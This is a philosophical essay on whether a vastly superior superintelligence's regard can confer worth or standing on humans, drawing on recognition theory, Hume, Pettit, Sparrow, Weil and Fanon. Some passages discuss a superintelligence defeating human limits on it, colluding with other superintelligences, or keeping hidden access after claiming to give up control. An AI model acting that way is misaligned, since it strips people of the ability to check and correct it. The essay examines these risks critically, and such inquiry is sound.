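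The reply is not very convincing. An adult who passes the cake to a teddy bear is being kind to the child, and has not recognised the bear as someone who can make claims. People also trust a friend about money, politics and directions while ignoring what he says about rocks. It seems more natural to say that recognising someone gives their judgements about others some weight but does not commit us to accepting all of them.

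Even if Brandom is right about the commitment, people don't always live up to it. A woman may respect her friends, know that they all respect her, and still be unable to respect herself. Brandom's argument could show that she is inconsistent, but not that she has a secure sense of standing.

Transitivity also raises a problem about dependence. Mara ends up recognising herself because she accepts the superintelligence's judgement that she is someone to recognise, so she seems to be taking another's word for her own standing. Brandom says that the authority she accepts is only "provisional and defeasible", which means that good enough reasons could override it. This is a real safeguard between neighbours, since each often has grounds for thinking the other mistaken. Mara would be free in principle to overrule the superintelligence's judgement of her, but if it had been right every time she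 could check, she might never have grounds to do so. A large difference in ability can therefore weaken the safeguard, even though the derivation never mentions ability.

In Brandom's defence, the judgement that Mara accepts is that her own judgements count. A teacher may tell a shy student that her objections are worth hearing, and the student may at first believe it only because the teacher said so. Once she starts to object, including to the teacher, she is no longer simply deferring. This is close to what Fichte meant by upbringing, and it works only if the teacher is prepared to lose some arguments.

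The dependence would be more worrying if the superintelligence withdrew its recognition. Brandom's premises concern only whom it recognises, so they imply nothing about Mara if it refuses to recognise her. But a person who had learned to respect herself on its authority would find it hard to dismiss its contempt after accepting its approval.

### What a demand takes for granted

Darwall applied Fichte's idea of the summons to demands in general. One of his examples is a sergeant who orders her platoon to fall in. She could push the soldiers into line while assuming only that they have bodies. By giving an order, she assumes that they can understand it as a reason for acting, act on it, and hold themselves responsible if they don't. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence, and he argues that nobody can sincerely address a demand to someone without assuming that the person has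 it.

Darwall thinks that even God can put people under an obligation only by addressing them as beings who could blame themselves for disobeying, and not just regret the punishment. Threats alone could frighten them into obeying but would not obligate them. To blame themselves, they must be able to look at their own conduct from the point of view of someone entitled to make the demand. Darwall concludes that whoever makes a demand and whoever receives it share a basic authority as free and rational beings, despite any difference in rank.

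The argument probably does not establish equal authority. Darwall wants to show that people are competent to hold both themselves and others to account. A slaveholder who blames a slave for being late assumes that the slave could have come on time and can see that he is at fault, but doesn't seem to assume that the slave may blame him in return. Darwall can answer that a demand differs from coercion only if the person who receives it could freely accept the authority behind it, and no slave could reasonably accept a slaveholder's authority. This is a good reason to think that the slaveholder's demands are illegitimate, but it relies on a view about what free people could reasonably accept, not just on the fact that he made a demand.

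The argument also applies only to beings that make demands. An order would at least treat Mara as someone who could refuse, but the superintelligence might never give her one. It could instead change the timetable, adjust her salary and put the new depot somewhere convenient for her, until she did what it wanted of her own accord. Since it would not be demanding anything, it would not have to assume that she could hold anyone to account.

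### Kant's higher beings

Kant's *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786) directly addresses equality with superior beings. The essay retells the opening chapters of Genesis as an account of how humans acquired reason. They first learn to choose new foods, to restrain their sexual desires and to think about the future. Finally, a man tells a sheep that nature gave it its fleece for his benefit, and he takes the fleece. He also dimly realises that he may not say anything like this to another human being.

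At this point, Kant says, humans became the equals of all rational beings, whatever their rank. Each can claim to be an end in himself, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Kant extends this equality even to higher beings who surpass humans beyond all comparison in natural gifts, and says those gifts give them no right to deal with people as they please. He also says the equality does not come from reason as a tool for getting what one wants. If it did, a being with a better tool might have a claim to a higher status.

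The story by itself proves very little. Kant warns that conjecture may fill gaps in a history, but that a history made entirely of conjecture would be little better than a novel. *Kant on the history and development of practical reason* argues that this unusual essay is consistent with the rest of his philosophy, so it is reasonable to look for support in his account of dignity elsewhere. In that account, a person's status depends on being able to act on moral principles. A being either has this capacity or lacks it, so one that reasons faster does not thereby have more dignity.

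One objection to Kant's sheep example is that if reason entitles humans to use sheep, some further capacity might entitle a higher being to use humans. Kant could reply that humans, unlike sheep, can claim to be ends, and that another being's extra capacity wouldn't take this away. The reply is fairly strong, but it assumes that the ability to make such a claim is what matters. A higher being might disagree, just as many people now think Kant was wrong about the sheep.

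Kant denies that higher beings may treat people however they like, but he leaves open whether one of them could have some other right to govern. He also doesn't explain in this passage how people could hold such a being to account if it went wrong.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

Suppose the superintelligence closes the depot for a reason involving so many connected facts that no human could work through it in a lifetime. It honestly tells Mara that it can't explain.

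This need not destroy the competence Darwall requires of her. If the superintelligence orders her to send the buses to another depot, she can understand the order, carry it out, and blame herself if she forgets. Soldiers often do this without knowing the plan. She does need some idea of why the superintelligence is entitled to give orders, or she will be obeying out of habit or fear. But that may be far easier to understand than its reason for a particular decision. For example, the town may have voted to put it in charge of the buses.

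Mara has more difficulty when she makes demands of her own. The superintelligence can hold itself to account, but she can't tell whether its answers are good. A patient who distrusts a surgeon can ask another surgeon, but no human could give Mara a second opinion. She can still demand three months' notice, or insist that it keep a promise to find new jobs for the drivers, because she can check these things herself. Even then, it might say it broke the promise for a reason she couldn't follow. If she has to accept this answer every time, her right to complain is worth very little.

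Kant's kind of equality is easier to preserve, since Mara's claim to be an end doesn't depend on her understanding anyone else's reasons. But although Kant says that higher beings may not treat her as they please, she can't tell a whim from a reason too complicated for her to understand. The letter about the depot would read the same whether the superintelligence scrupulously respected her claim or ignored it.

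How serious this is depends on why she can't follow the reasons. A proof with ten million steps is too long for anyone to read, but a person could pick any step and check it. If the superintelligence's reasons are like this, Mara can question parts of them and appeal to standards they share, as Fichte's injured party does when she invites the offender to judge alongside her. If the reasons depend on concepts or values that humans don't have, she can't check any of the steps. The two might still share enough to recognise each other over some things, such as whether a bus was late or whether one of them had lied. But if the superintelligence told her that closing the depot was right, she would not know what it meant by "right".

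## Does a superior's regard create worth or respond to it?

When the superintelligence tells Mara that she matters, it could be reporting something that was already true, as a doctor does when she says that a child has measles. Or it could be making it true by saying so, as a registrar does when he pronounces a couple married, in which case Mara owes her importance to the superintelligence.

Recognition theorists have models for both possibilities. On the response model, people recognise someone by acknowledging features she already has. On the attribution model, sometimes called the generation model, they give her a status she did not have before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* describes this as the contrast between "knowing" a person and "making" one. Brandom's account, on which people acquire authority by recognising each other, is closer to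 the attribution model.

Neither model easily supports the idea that people could get their worth from a superior's regard. If the regard is a response, the person already had the worth and the superintelligence only noticed it. If the regard creates the worth, the superintelligence could apparently have given a lamp post the same worth by admiring it, and Mara would lose hers if the superintelligence changed its mind. Socrates raises a similar difficulty in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

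### Capacities, demands and recognition

Laitinen (2002), in *Interpersonal recognition*, defended the response model against the view that recognition is the source of all norms and reasons. Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, gives the fullest version of his argument. He argues that recognition has to come last. Someone must first have enough of the capacities that make her a person, such as self-consciousness, deliberation and the ability to take responsibility. These capacities ground moral and other demands on everyone else, and other people recognise her by responding to those demands.

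His main argument is moral. If people had moral status only when others recognised them, a society of consistent racists would do nothing wrong, because the people it refused to recognise would have no status to violate. Requiring both capacities and recognition, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does, doesn't solve this problem, since the victims would still lack recognition. And if recognition were enough without any capacities, even a stone could be a person.

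The argument is just as strong when there is only one recogniser. If Mara's status came from the superintelligence's regard, the superintelligence could never wrong her by withholding that regard, because she would have no claim to it until she received it.

Laitinen nevertheless thinks that recognition is part of being a person in the fullest sense. He compares a person to a building, which may match the architect's plan more or less completely. On his view, what completes a person need not be what entitles her to respect. Somebody with all the relevant capacities whom nobody recognises has every moral claim that other people have, but lacks the social existence that completes a person. So if everyone ignored Mara, she would lose something important but keep her right to complain about it. Calling such a victim less than fully a person is awkward, and Laitinen accepts that we could define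 persons by their capacities alone without losing anything morally.

One objection is that capacities depend on recognition, as Fichte's remarks on upbringing imply. Laitinen replies that a child's potential already places demands on adults, and that by responding to them, adults help the child acquire adult capacities, which ground further demands. A superior being could therefore help produce the features that give people their status, but it would do so by bringing them up, as parents do, and not simply by thinking well of them.

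A harder problem is that a superintelligence's far greater capacities might seem to give it a far higher status than Mara. Laitinen treats personhood as a threshold, so a being well above it is no more a person than one just above it. But the separate capacities might still matter by degrees, so he suggests a further norm of equality, which works like an officer's order. A soldier under orders has a reason to obey and also a reason to disregard some of the arguments for doing something else. Similarly, someone who accepts the norm of equality has a reason to respect other persons and a reason to disregard how clever they are. Laitinen thinks one could defend the response model with or without this norm. Without it, a superintelligence could perceive all of Mara's capacities accurately and still conclude that its own interests counted for more.

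### Honneth's choice and Ikäheimo's objection

Honneth replied to Laitinen and three other critics in *Grounding recognition* (2002). He returned to the choice between the models in *Anerkennung als Ideologie* ("Recognition as Ideology", 2004), an essay about praise that keeps people compliant. He sees some appeal in the attribution model, because recognition does seem to affect the person who receives it. But if recognisers merely assign good qualities to people, they can't be right or wrong about them, and Honneth would be unable to explain why some praise is justified and other praise is a trick.

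Honneth therefore chooses the response model, although it commits him to values that exist before anyone responds to them. He tries to keep this commitment modest by holding that these values change over history and that people learn to perceive them by growing up in a particular way of life, until doing so becomes second nature. But a standard that people learn from their culture may be valid only there. Honneth responds with a theory of moral progress, in which ways of recognising people improve as they enable people to identify with more of their abilities and become more autonomous. His argument relies heavily on this theory, but he only sketches it. If he is right about upbringing, a superintelligence also might not see what people value in each other, because intelligence is not the same as having grown up among them.

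In *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, Ikäheimo objects that Honneth and Laitinen have reversed Hegel's idea. Hegel wanted to explain how creatures driven by animal desire become persons. Such creatures have no norms or practical reasons, and they value nothing for its own sake. If these things exist only for persons, and creatures become persons through recognition, then recognition can't begin as a response to them.

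Ikäheimo supports this with an argument about love, by which he means caring about someone's happiness for that person's own sake. Someone trying to justify such love might say that the loved person is useful, but that is irrelevant to loving her for her own sake. They might instead say that she is valuable in herself, but this only tells others that the speaker values her, without giving them a reason to do the same. Ikäheimo concludes that nothing has value in itself except from the point of view of someone who loves.

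This seems hasty, because one could also say that she can suffer or flourish. Ikäheimo thinks a person's vulnerability can cause love but not justify it. Yet he also describes love as a response to the claims a vulnerable person presents. If she has claims, others had something to respond to before they loved her.

His proposal is closer to Laitinen's view than his objection suggests. He says that recognition responds to "real personhood" and produces "status-personhood". For example, people respond to someone's rationality by respecting her, and this gives her the status of a co-author of the norms they live by. Mara could reason about bus depots before the superintelligence noticed her, but she could not help make the rules for closing them until others treated her as someone who could. On this proposal, a superior can give her an effective say, but her claim to one comes from what she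 is already like.

### Does she have to recognise it in return?

People can respond well to something that never responds back. A nurse who draws the curtain around an unconscious patient shows him adequate regard, even if he never finds out. Laitinen describes adequate regard as a wider notion of recognition, but many theorists hold that recognition has to be mutual. Ikäheimo's earlier definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the recognised person to take the recogniser as "a relevant judge". Kojève's master does not see his slave that way, so the master gets no recognition in this sense. The same is true of someone whose only admirer is a criminal he despises.

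Laitinen (2010), in *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, finds something right in both ideas. People want recognition from those whose judgement they respect. They also want others to respond properly to everything that matters about them, including their needs and achievements, not just their ability to recognise others. He therefore distinguishes recognising someone from successfully giving them recognition. The superintelligence could recognise Mara by judging her correctly and treating her accordingly, even if she thought it was only a tool. But she would get recognition from it only once she saw it as capable of giving recognition.

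This is partly a decision about how to use words, as Laitinen accepts, but it helps with the question of worth. Mara's opinion of the superintelligence affects whether its regard can mean anything to her, but not whether she deserves that regard.

Adequate regard for a person also requires more than adequate regard for a forest. Laitinen (2012), in *Misrecognition, Misrecognition, and Fallibility*, says that respecting someone's autonomy includes honouring her choices even when one thinks she is mistaken. The parents in Darwall's example, who press broccoli on their child, fail to do this. The superintelligence would also fail to show Mara adequate regard if it treated her very well but denied that it had to answer to her, because it would be responding to her needs and talents but not to her ability to make claims.

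Laitinen adds that a person has her claims whether or not she voices them, and that she and everyone around her may be wrong about what those claims are. He says that only fallible beings fail to recognise people, and that gods or angels might respond fully to one another's need for recognition. An infallible being's favourable judgement would be perfect evidence that Mara had worth, but it would not give her that worth.

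### Wolterstorff's argument from God's love

The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff has made the most developed case that a superior's regard can create worth. His book *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) argues that human beings have rights because God loves them. Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, asks whether people would continue to recognise human rights if they lost their belief in God. Redmond (2017), in *Against Wolterstorff’s Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

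1. A right is a legitimate claim to treatment that befits the worth of the person who has it.
2. Human rights belong to people simply because they are human, so they must rest on a worth that every human being has.
3. This worth must depend on some feature. All humans must have the feature, nothing else may have it, and it must explain why some ways of treating humans are unacceptable.
4. Capacities such as rational agency fail the test, because some humans never acquire them. All humans share human nature, but this alone doesn't explain the worth of someone with a severe cognitive impairment.
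5. If God loves every human being, and this love bestows worth, then being loved by God is a feature of the right kind.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fourth step. A review in the Presbyterian Outlook quotes Wolterstorff's fear that if dignity depends on reason, "the less rational among us will be systematically demeaned". A vastly more rational being could worsen this fear, since every human would then be among the less rational.

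The fifth step requires a kind of love that bestows worth, and Wolterstorff thinks that some kinds do not. A person who loves a painting for its beauty is responding to worth it already has. Benevolence can improve someone's life, but the benefit does not depend on the motive, since a meal does a hungry man the same good whatever the cook's reasons for making it. In the original version of the argument, Wolterstorff therefore relied on attachment. He describes a boy named Nathan who loves a stuffed animal because he has bonded with it, though he knows that it is ugly and that other toys are nicer. Wolterstorff thought that God's attachment to human beings gives each of them great worth.

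Critics soon attacked this argument. According to First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, Paul Weithman compared it to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, a children's story in which a boy's love makes a toy rabbit real. The Immanent Frame's *Not a foundation but a raft* (2009) objects that even if every secular account of rights fails, an account based on one Christian conception of God raises more questions than it answers.

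In the example of Nathan, a visitor who threw Nathan's toy in the bin would be doing wrong, but he would wrong Nathan, not the toy. According to Redmond, Wolterstorff now concedes this problem in his own account. God's attachment may explain why a person who harms a human being wrongs God, but not why he wrongs the human being.

The same would be true of Mara if the superintelligence's attachment to her were the only source of her worth. Somebody who stole her bicycle would wrong the superintelligence rather than Mara. If the superintelligence took the bicycle, it would wrong nobody, except perhaps itself. This account gives Mara no standing of her own, least of all against the superintelligence.

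### The lonely monarch

Wolterstorff replied by replacing attachment with a different kind of love, the desire for friendship. He imagines a good and beloved monarch who is lonely and chooses a few of his subjects as friends. The choice honours them, and Wolterstorff argues that honour bestows worth, though he admits that this is "somewhat mysterious". His evidence is that an honoured person can be wronged in new ways. For example, a neighbour who was not chosen snubs the chosen friend by saying "Big deal!". On this account, God honours all human beings by wanting their friendship. Wolterstorff adds that God's choice is not arbitrary, because humans, unlike crocodiles, have the potential for friendship with him.

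This version is better than the first, because the snub wrongs the honoured person as well as, perhaps, the monarch. But Jordan Wessling has argued that Wolterstorff still faces a dilemma like the one in the *Euthyphro*, and the remark about crocodiles shows how it might arise. If the potential for friendship already gives people worth, God's desire is a response to that worth. If it doesn't, we still need to know how God's desire could give them worth.

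Wolterstorff could say that the potential only makes people eligible. A law degree makes someone eligible to be a judge, but she isn't a judge until somebody appoints her. This would explain why God doesn't choose crocodiles. It would also imply that a human being God did not want as a friend would lack this worth, which brings back Laitinen's point about the racists. Many believers would answer that God wants everyone's friendship, but the Canons of Dort, a seventeenth-century statement of Reformed doctrine, teach that God chose some people for salvation and passed over others. It is even less clear why a superintelligence would want to be friends with everyone.

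Redmond attacks the evidence about new wrongs. He calls one of the chosen subjects James, and imagines that the monarch never wanted his friendship but that James and his neighbour both believe the monarch did. The neighbour's sneer seems to wrong James in the same way, so the monarch's desire can't be what makes the wrong possible. As Redmond notes, this depends partly on how one counts ways of being wronged. His other example is more convincing. If James wins a car and the neighbour says "Big deal!", this is also a snub, but nobody thinks owning a car gives James more worth. In both cases the neighbour belittles something good in James's life, and so disrespects someone who already has worth.

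The monarch has given no honour to the subjects he did not choose, but he still must not torture them. They must have a basic standing that did not come from his friendship, and the chosen few presumably had it too.

Redmond's objections remove a reason to believe that God's love bestows worth, but they don't show that it can't. They also leave open how people who never acquire the capacities for rational agency could have worth. Laitinen faces the same problem, and suggests that people might have moral status through some other relation to these capacities. A person may have had them in the past, have the potential to develop them, or belong to a species whose normal members have them. Lacking them is a loss for a human but not for a frog. Laitinen does not claim to have shown that such a relation is enough. But even if it isn't, we would still lack a reason to think that a superior's regard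 could give these people moral status.

### What a superior can confer

Even if all these objections are right, people can still confer some kinds of standing on one another, as employers, voters and registrars do. Laitinen treats this as a separate sense of "recognition", in which people grant somebody a role, such as citizen, officer or legal owner, that gives others new reasons to treat her in certain ways. A superior's regard may therefore be able to create this kind of standing even if it cannot create the kind the objections concern.

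Moral standing is the authority a person has, simply as a person, to object. Suppose the superintelligence wants the depot's land and lies to Mara that the roof is unsafe. She can object to the lie whether or not the superintelligence has any regard for her. If the response model is right, the superintelligence can ignore her standing, but it did not give it to her and cannot take it away.

Institutional standing comes with a legal right or an office. The superintelligence might appoint Mara as depot inspector, with the authority to delay any closure for six months. This would give her standing she didn't have before, because the depot manager could no longer refuse to show her the accounts. The job could have gone to a colleague, or the superintelligence might have drawn lots for it, but an office can be worth having even if nobody deserved it more than anyone else. An office can also end,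 and whether Mara's would be secure under a ruler with unchecked power is a further question.

Even so, a ruler can't create an office by regard alone. Ikäheimo argues that social norms and institutions exist only as long as enough people acknowledge them, and that obeying out of fear of force doesn't count as acknowledgement. If managers and drivers all ignored Mara's instructions, she would have only a title and a badge. In *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, Ikäheimo (2022) also distinguishes recognition between individuals from what institutions provide. The superintelligence could appoint Mara without caring about her, or be devoted to her and never give her a job.

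An office gives its holder the authority to object only if the holder is able to object. The emperor Caligula is said to have planned to make his horse a consul. However well the horse was treated, it could not have complained if the Senate had ignored it. A ruler can give a title to almost anything, but the title gives standing only to a being that can make claims or has someone to make them on its behalf.

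Relational standing comes from a person's place in a particular relationship. Suppose that Mara and the superintelligence have talked over the day's delays every evening for years, and that each has come to count on it. If the superintelligence stopped one evening without a word, she could fairly ask for an explanation. Her colleague, who has the same moral standing and might hold the same office, could not. The superintelligence's regard helps create this standing but can't create it alone. Wolterstorff's monarch only wants to be friends with his subjects, and they could decline. Mara would likewise lack relational standing if the superintelligence had merely decided to be fond of her and she had never stayed to talk.

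## Can the powerful give standing to those they rule?

The superintelligence can make Mara a depot inspector, but it can also dismiss her the first time she delays a closure. If nothing stops it, she can object only as long as it tolerates her objections. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice has no place between parties so unequal.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asks when people need justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need to own anything. Starving shipwreck survivors would ignore ownership to stay alive. He concludes that people have rules of justice because the rules are useful in ordinary conditions. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac counts a rough equality of power among those conditions.

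Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He says humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission. As *Hume on Resentment* points out, Hume describes their position in social terms such as command, obedience and tenure, yet denies that this would be a society, because a society requires some equality. The creatures' interests would not help to shape the rules, as the interests of a society's members do.

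Under a superintelligence, humans would be the weaker creatures. Mara is treated gently, and the result looks much like Feinberg's Nowheresville. Feinberg simply supposed that nobody there had rights, whereas Hume argues that rights would not develop because the strong would have no use for them.

Hume also discusses real cases. He says Europeans' great superiority over American Indians "tempted" the Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and so to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that men in many countries hold women in something like slavery, but women commonly win a share of men's rights through charm and skill. So the women he describes are protected by an influence over men that his imaginary creatures lack.

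Hume explains why the stronger party would have no incentive to adopt rules, but it doesn't follow that the weaker party has no claims. The weak creatures he imagines evidently feel resentment, even if it has no effect, and on Darwall's account resentment addresses a demand to someone. A creature that resents the theft of its food already takes itself to have a claim to it. If standing rests on the capacity to make claims, as Laitinen's argument suggests, weakness doesn't remove it. Hume's argument is more useful for judging how long a rule is likely to last when only the weaker side benefits from it.

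### The pets of kind owners

Hume's creatures have to rely on human kindness. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who has helped to revive the republican tradition of thought about liberty, argues that people in such a position are unfree however kindly others treat them. By his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and nothing forces them to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax inspector interferes with people but doesn't dominate them if the law limits what she can take and they can appeal.

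One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. But the law and customs of the time would have let him forbid much more, so even when he is generous, she acts only with his permission.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel or behave. A very shy man may look away from a neighbour who has no power over him, and a wife who has never thought of disobeying her husband may look him in the eye comfortably even if he has power over her.

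Sparrow applies these ideas to AI. Many people who worry about superintelligence have asked how to make it friendly, so that it keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He accepts that AI can often serve as a tool, and he considers a friendly superintelligence that would find out what people want and do it. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The ruler must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop the ruler if they remain unconvinced. Their final check on a government is that they can overthrow it. The literature on superintelligence generally assumes that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit it, so only its own wishes would hold it back. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, much as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them.

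Suppose that designers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never turn on people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. If the machine merely never wanted to harm anyone, he says, people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine limited in this way would count as an agent. Making its motives unchangeable could also make permanent any slight error in its idea of what was good for people.

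This last point is Sparrow's best, because it shows why people would need some way to correct even a ruler that was certain to mean well. His argument from mere ability is easier to doubt. An army could overthrow almost any elected government if all the soldiers wanted to, yet few people conclude that the citizens of a democracy are the army's pets. A republican can reply that the soldiers would have to agree, that some would refuse, and that the rest of the country could make a coup very hard to carry out. A single superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation would face far fewer obstacles. So the comparison shows that mere ability isn't enough for domination, but it does little to reassure Mara.

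### As though there were equality

The French philosopher Simone Weil, writing in 1942, agreed that the strong have no natural motive to be just to the weak. Her example, taken from the Greek historian Thucydides, was Athens's demand in 416 BC that the small island of Melos submit to it. The Athenian envoys said that questions of justice arise only between parties with equal power to compel each other, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians refused, and the Athenians eventually killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

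Weil thought that the envoys had described natural behaviour accurately, but she denied that it was just. She wrote that justice, for the stronger party in an unequal relationship, consists in behaving exactly as though the two were equal, in every detail, including tone of voice. A small slip may be enough to push the weaker party back into the condition of a thing, just as a slight knock can freeze water that has stayed liquid below freezing point. Those who treat the weak as equals make them a gift of the human status that fate had taken away. She thought the weaker party should be grateful and shouldn't imagine that the two are really equal in strength.

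Weil thought that the stronger party owes the weaker one this treatment, even if it is a gift, and does wrong by withholding it. She held that the Gospels make no distinction between justice and love of one's neighbour. She thought people invented the distinction, and that it lets the rich feel pleased with themselves when they give. The gift may seem no better than a gratuity in Nowheresville, but on Weil's view the weaker party has a genuine grievance if it doesn't come, which Hume's gentle usage doesn't provide, although she has no means of acting on that grievance.

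Meeting Weil's standard also takes much more than good manners. If the superintelligence and Mara had equal power, it couldn't simply close the depot over her objection. It would have to persuade her, offer her something in return, or put the question to a vote and accept the result. To behave exactly as though they were equal, it would have to lose some of these disputes, including some where it was right.

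A superintelligence could do all this while keeping its power, and Sparrow would point out that it could stop whenever it liked. He would be right, but Weil was describing how the strong should behave, and Sparrow is asking how secure the weak are if the strong don't behave that way. A superior that accepted Weil's standard would also have reason to care about the security of the weak, because equals don't have to rely on each other's saintliness.

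### Could a superior bind itself?

The superintelligence might pass a law that no depot can close without the inspector's consent, and promise to obey it. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot bind himself in this way, because someone who is bound only to himself can repeal the law and so release himself from it.

Still, rulers sometimes have good reason to let other people bind them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, which gives them the power to make promises that others will rely on. English kings used to lack this power. When Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, they could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had much more control over public finance. Lenders had better reason to expect repayment, so the government could borrow far more. A superintelligence might likewise accept limits so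 that people would trust it. But it would have less to gain if it needed nothing from them, not even the work that Hegel's master needed from his servant.

Somebody also has to enforce the limits. In 1215 King John of England agreed in Magna Carta that twenty-five barons could seize his castles and lands if he broke its terms. About ten weeks later the pope annulled the charter at John's request, and the two sides went to war. The barons at least had soldiers, but if Mara won a case against a superintelligence that also ran the police, she would have nobody independent to enforce the ruling. OpenAI's Strategic Futures team launched a blog about preserving individual rights in an age of AI with a post by the team's head, Dean Ball. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) begins with James Madison's question whether "parchment barriers" would be enough against "the encroaching spirit of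 power".

Madison's remedy was to divide power so that each branch of government had the means and the motive to resist the others. People could try this with a superintelligence by keeping some things under human control, such as the courts, the police and the electricity supply, but these would restrain it only if it couldn't get round them. Alternatively, there could be several superintelligences, each strong enough to stop the others. But they might agree, especially if their makers had built them in similar ways. Even if they didn't, people would depend on powerful protectors without having much power themselves. Most English peasants were in a similar position in 1215, when Magna Carta restrained the king but left the barons' serfs largely under their control.

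A superior could also give up some of its power permanently. The superintelligence might build a control system for the buses that obeyed only a human court, and then destroy its own access. Mara would still need to know that it had done so. If the design was too complicated for any human to check, she would have to take its word that it had kept no hidden access.

These difficulties are serious, but they don't show that a superior can never bind itself. Pettit's definition allows for degrees of domination. Sparrow's conclusion is so stark because he assumes that a superintelligence could defeat every limit people placed on it. If some limits were difficult or slow to break, they would still be worth having. A six-month delay that human judges could enforce would give Mara some standing, even if the superintelligence got its way in the end.

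### Freedom without a fight

Even if these arrangements work and Mara's rights are secure, she has those rights because the superintelligence chose to give them to her. The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon thought that freedom granted by a master leaves something important unchanged.

Fanon, who came from Martinique, a French Caribbean island where slavery lasted until 1848, argues in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that colonial masters were unlike Hegel's. The colonial master laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him, not recognition. He therefore never reaches the impasse that Kojève described, and has no reason of his own to seek a different relationship. Fanon thinks the colonial slave is also worse off than Hegel's servant, because he turns towards the master and wants to be like him, whereas Hegel's servant turns away from the master towards the thing he is making.

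In Fanon's account, the white master one day recognised the black slave without a conflict. This changed how the former slave lived without giving him a new life. He had never learned what it takes to win freedom, and when he fought for liberty and justice, he fought for his masters' versions of them. If he now challenges a white man, the white man tells him that there is no difference between them. The white man sounds generous, but he is dismissing the challenge without hearing it. A kind superintelligence could do the same to Mara by warmly agreeing that she was its equal and then closing the depot.

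Fanon's history is too simple. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt in 1791 that led to independence. In Fanon's native Martinique, an uprising in May 1848 forced the governor to proclaim abolition before the decree arrived from Paris. These facts don't entirely count against Fanon, because if people came to remember their freedom as a gift after their ancestors had fought for it, they had lost part of what the fight achieved.

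The claim that nobody can have standing without a struggle is harder to accept, because most people who can vote today did nothing to win that right, and their votes count just the same. But a struggle often leaves behind people who know each other, have resisted before and could do so again, which makes it harder for a ruler to take back what they won. On this reading, Fanon's worry is close to Pettit's. That worry would be especially hard to overcome in Mara's case, because if she and her neighbours defied the superintelligence over the depot and won, they might suspect that it had let them win.

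### Refusing the state's recognition

The political scientist Glen Coulthard, a member of the Yellowknives Dene First Nation, developed Fanon's argument in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014). Canadian courts and governments have increasingly recognised Indigenous rights since the 1970s, and the constitution has protected them since 1982. Coulthard argues that this recognition has kept colonial rule in place by gentler means. In his view, the Canadian state wants access to land more than recognition from Indigenous peoples, so it has little need to treat them as equals.

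The state also sets the terms of recognition. In the 1997 *Delgamuukw* case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title is a right to the land itself. But it added that governments may infringe this title for purposes such as mining, forestry and hydroelectric power if they can justify doing so. The court didn't reconsider how the Crown had come to be sovereign over the land.

Following Fanon, Coulthard adds that people who seek a ruler's recognition for long enough may come to want only what the ruler is willing to give. He recommends that Indigenous peoples stop treating the state as the judge of their worth, rebuild their own practices on the land, and use direct action such as blockades. He wants them to be much more sceptical when they deal with the state, but he doesn't tell them to ignore its courts, because they are a minority living under its laws.

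State recognition can still be worth having. In 2014 the Supreme Court declared that the Tsilhqot'in Nation held title to about 1,750 square kilometres of British Columbia, which gave it much stronger legal control over that land. But governments can override the title if they meet the court's test, so Coulthard's complaint that the state sets the terms still applies.

One might also defend the state by denying that it has to recognise citizens in the way they recognise each other. In *Pathologies of Recognition*, Canivez (2011) suggests that the usual model of reciprocity may not apply, because for Hegel an organised people is not separate from its state. This defence works only if citizens can see the state as their own, and Coulthard argues that many Indigenous people have good reason not to. It would help the superintelligence less, because the superintelligence is not made up of Mara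 and her neighbours.

Refusal would put less pressure on a superintelligence than on Canada. A blockade puts pressure on Canada because the state and its companies want to use the land behind it. If the superintelligence wanted neither Mara's land nor her work, she would have nothing to withhold. She could still stop measuring her worth by its approval, but that would give her no say over the depot.

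### Praise that keeps people in their place

Praise from a ruler may also make people less inclined to refuse. In his 2004 essay on recognition as ideology, Honneth discusses the slave whose owner praises his loyalty, the wife everyone admires for her housekeeping and the soldier everyone calls a hero. The praise gives them a reason to value themselves, and so to carry on in their roles. Honneth says that recognition has this effect only if it is positive and believable and picks out something distinctive about the person. Canivez describes a political version, in which citizens feel recognised when a nationalist leader talks of their country's pride and power, and this feeling allows the leader to use them.

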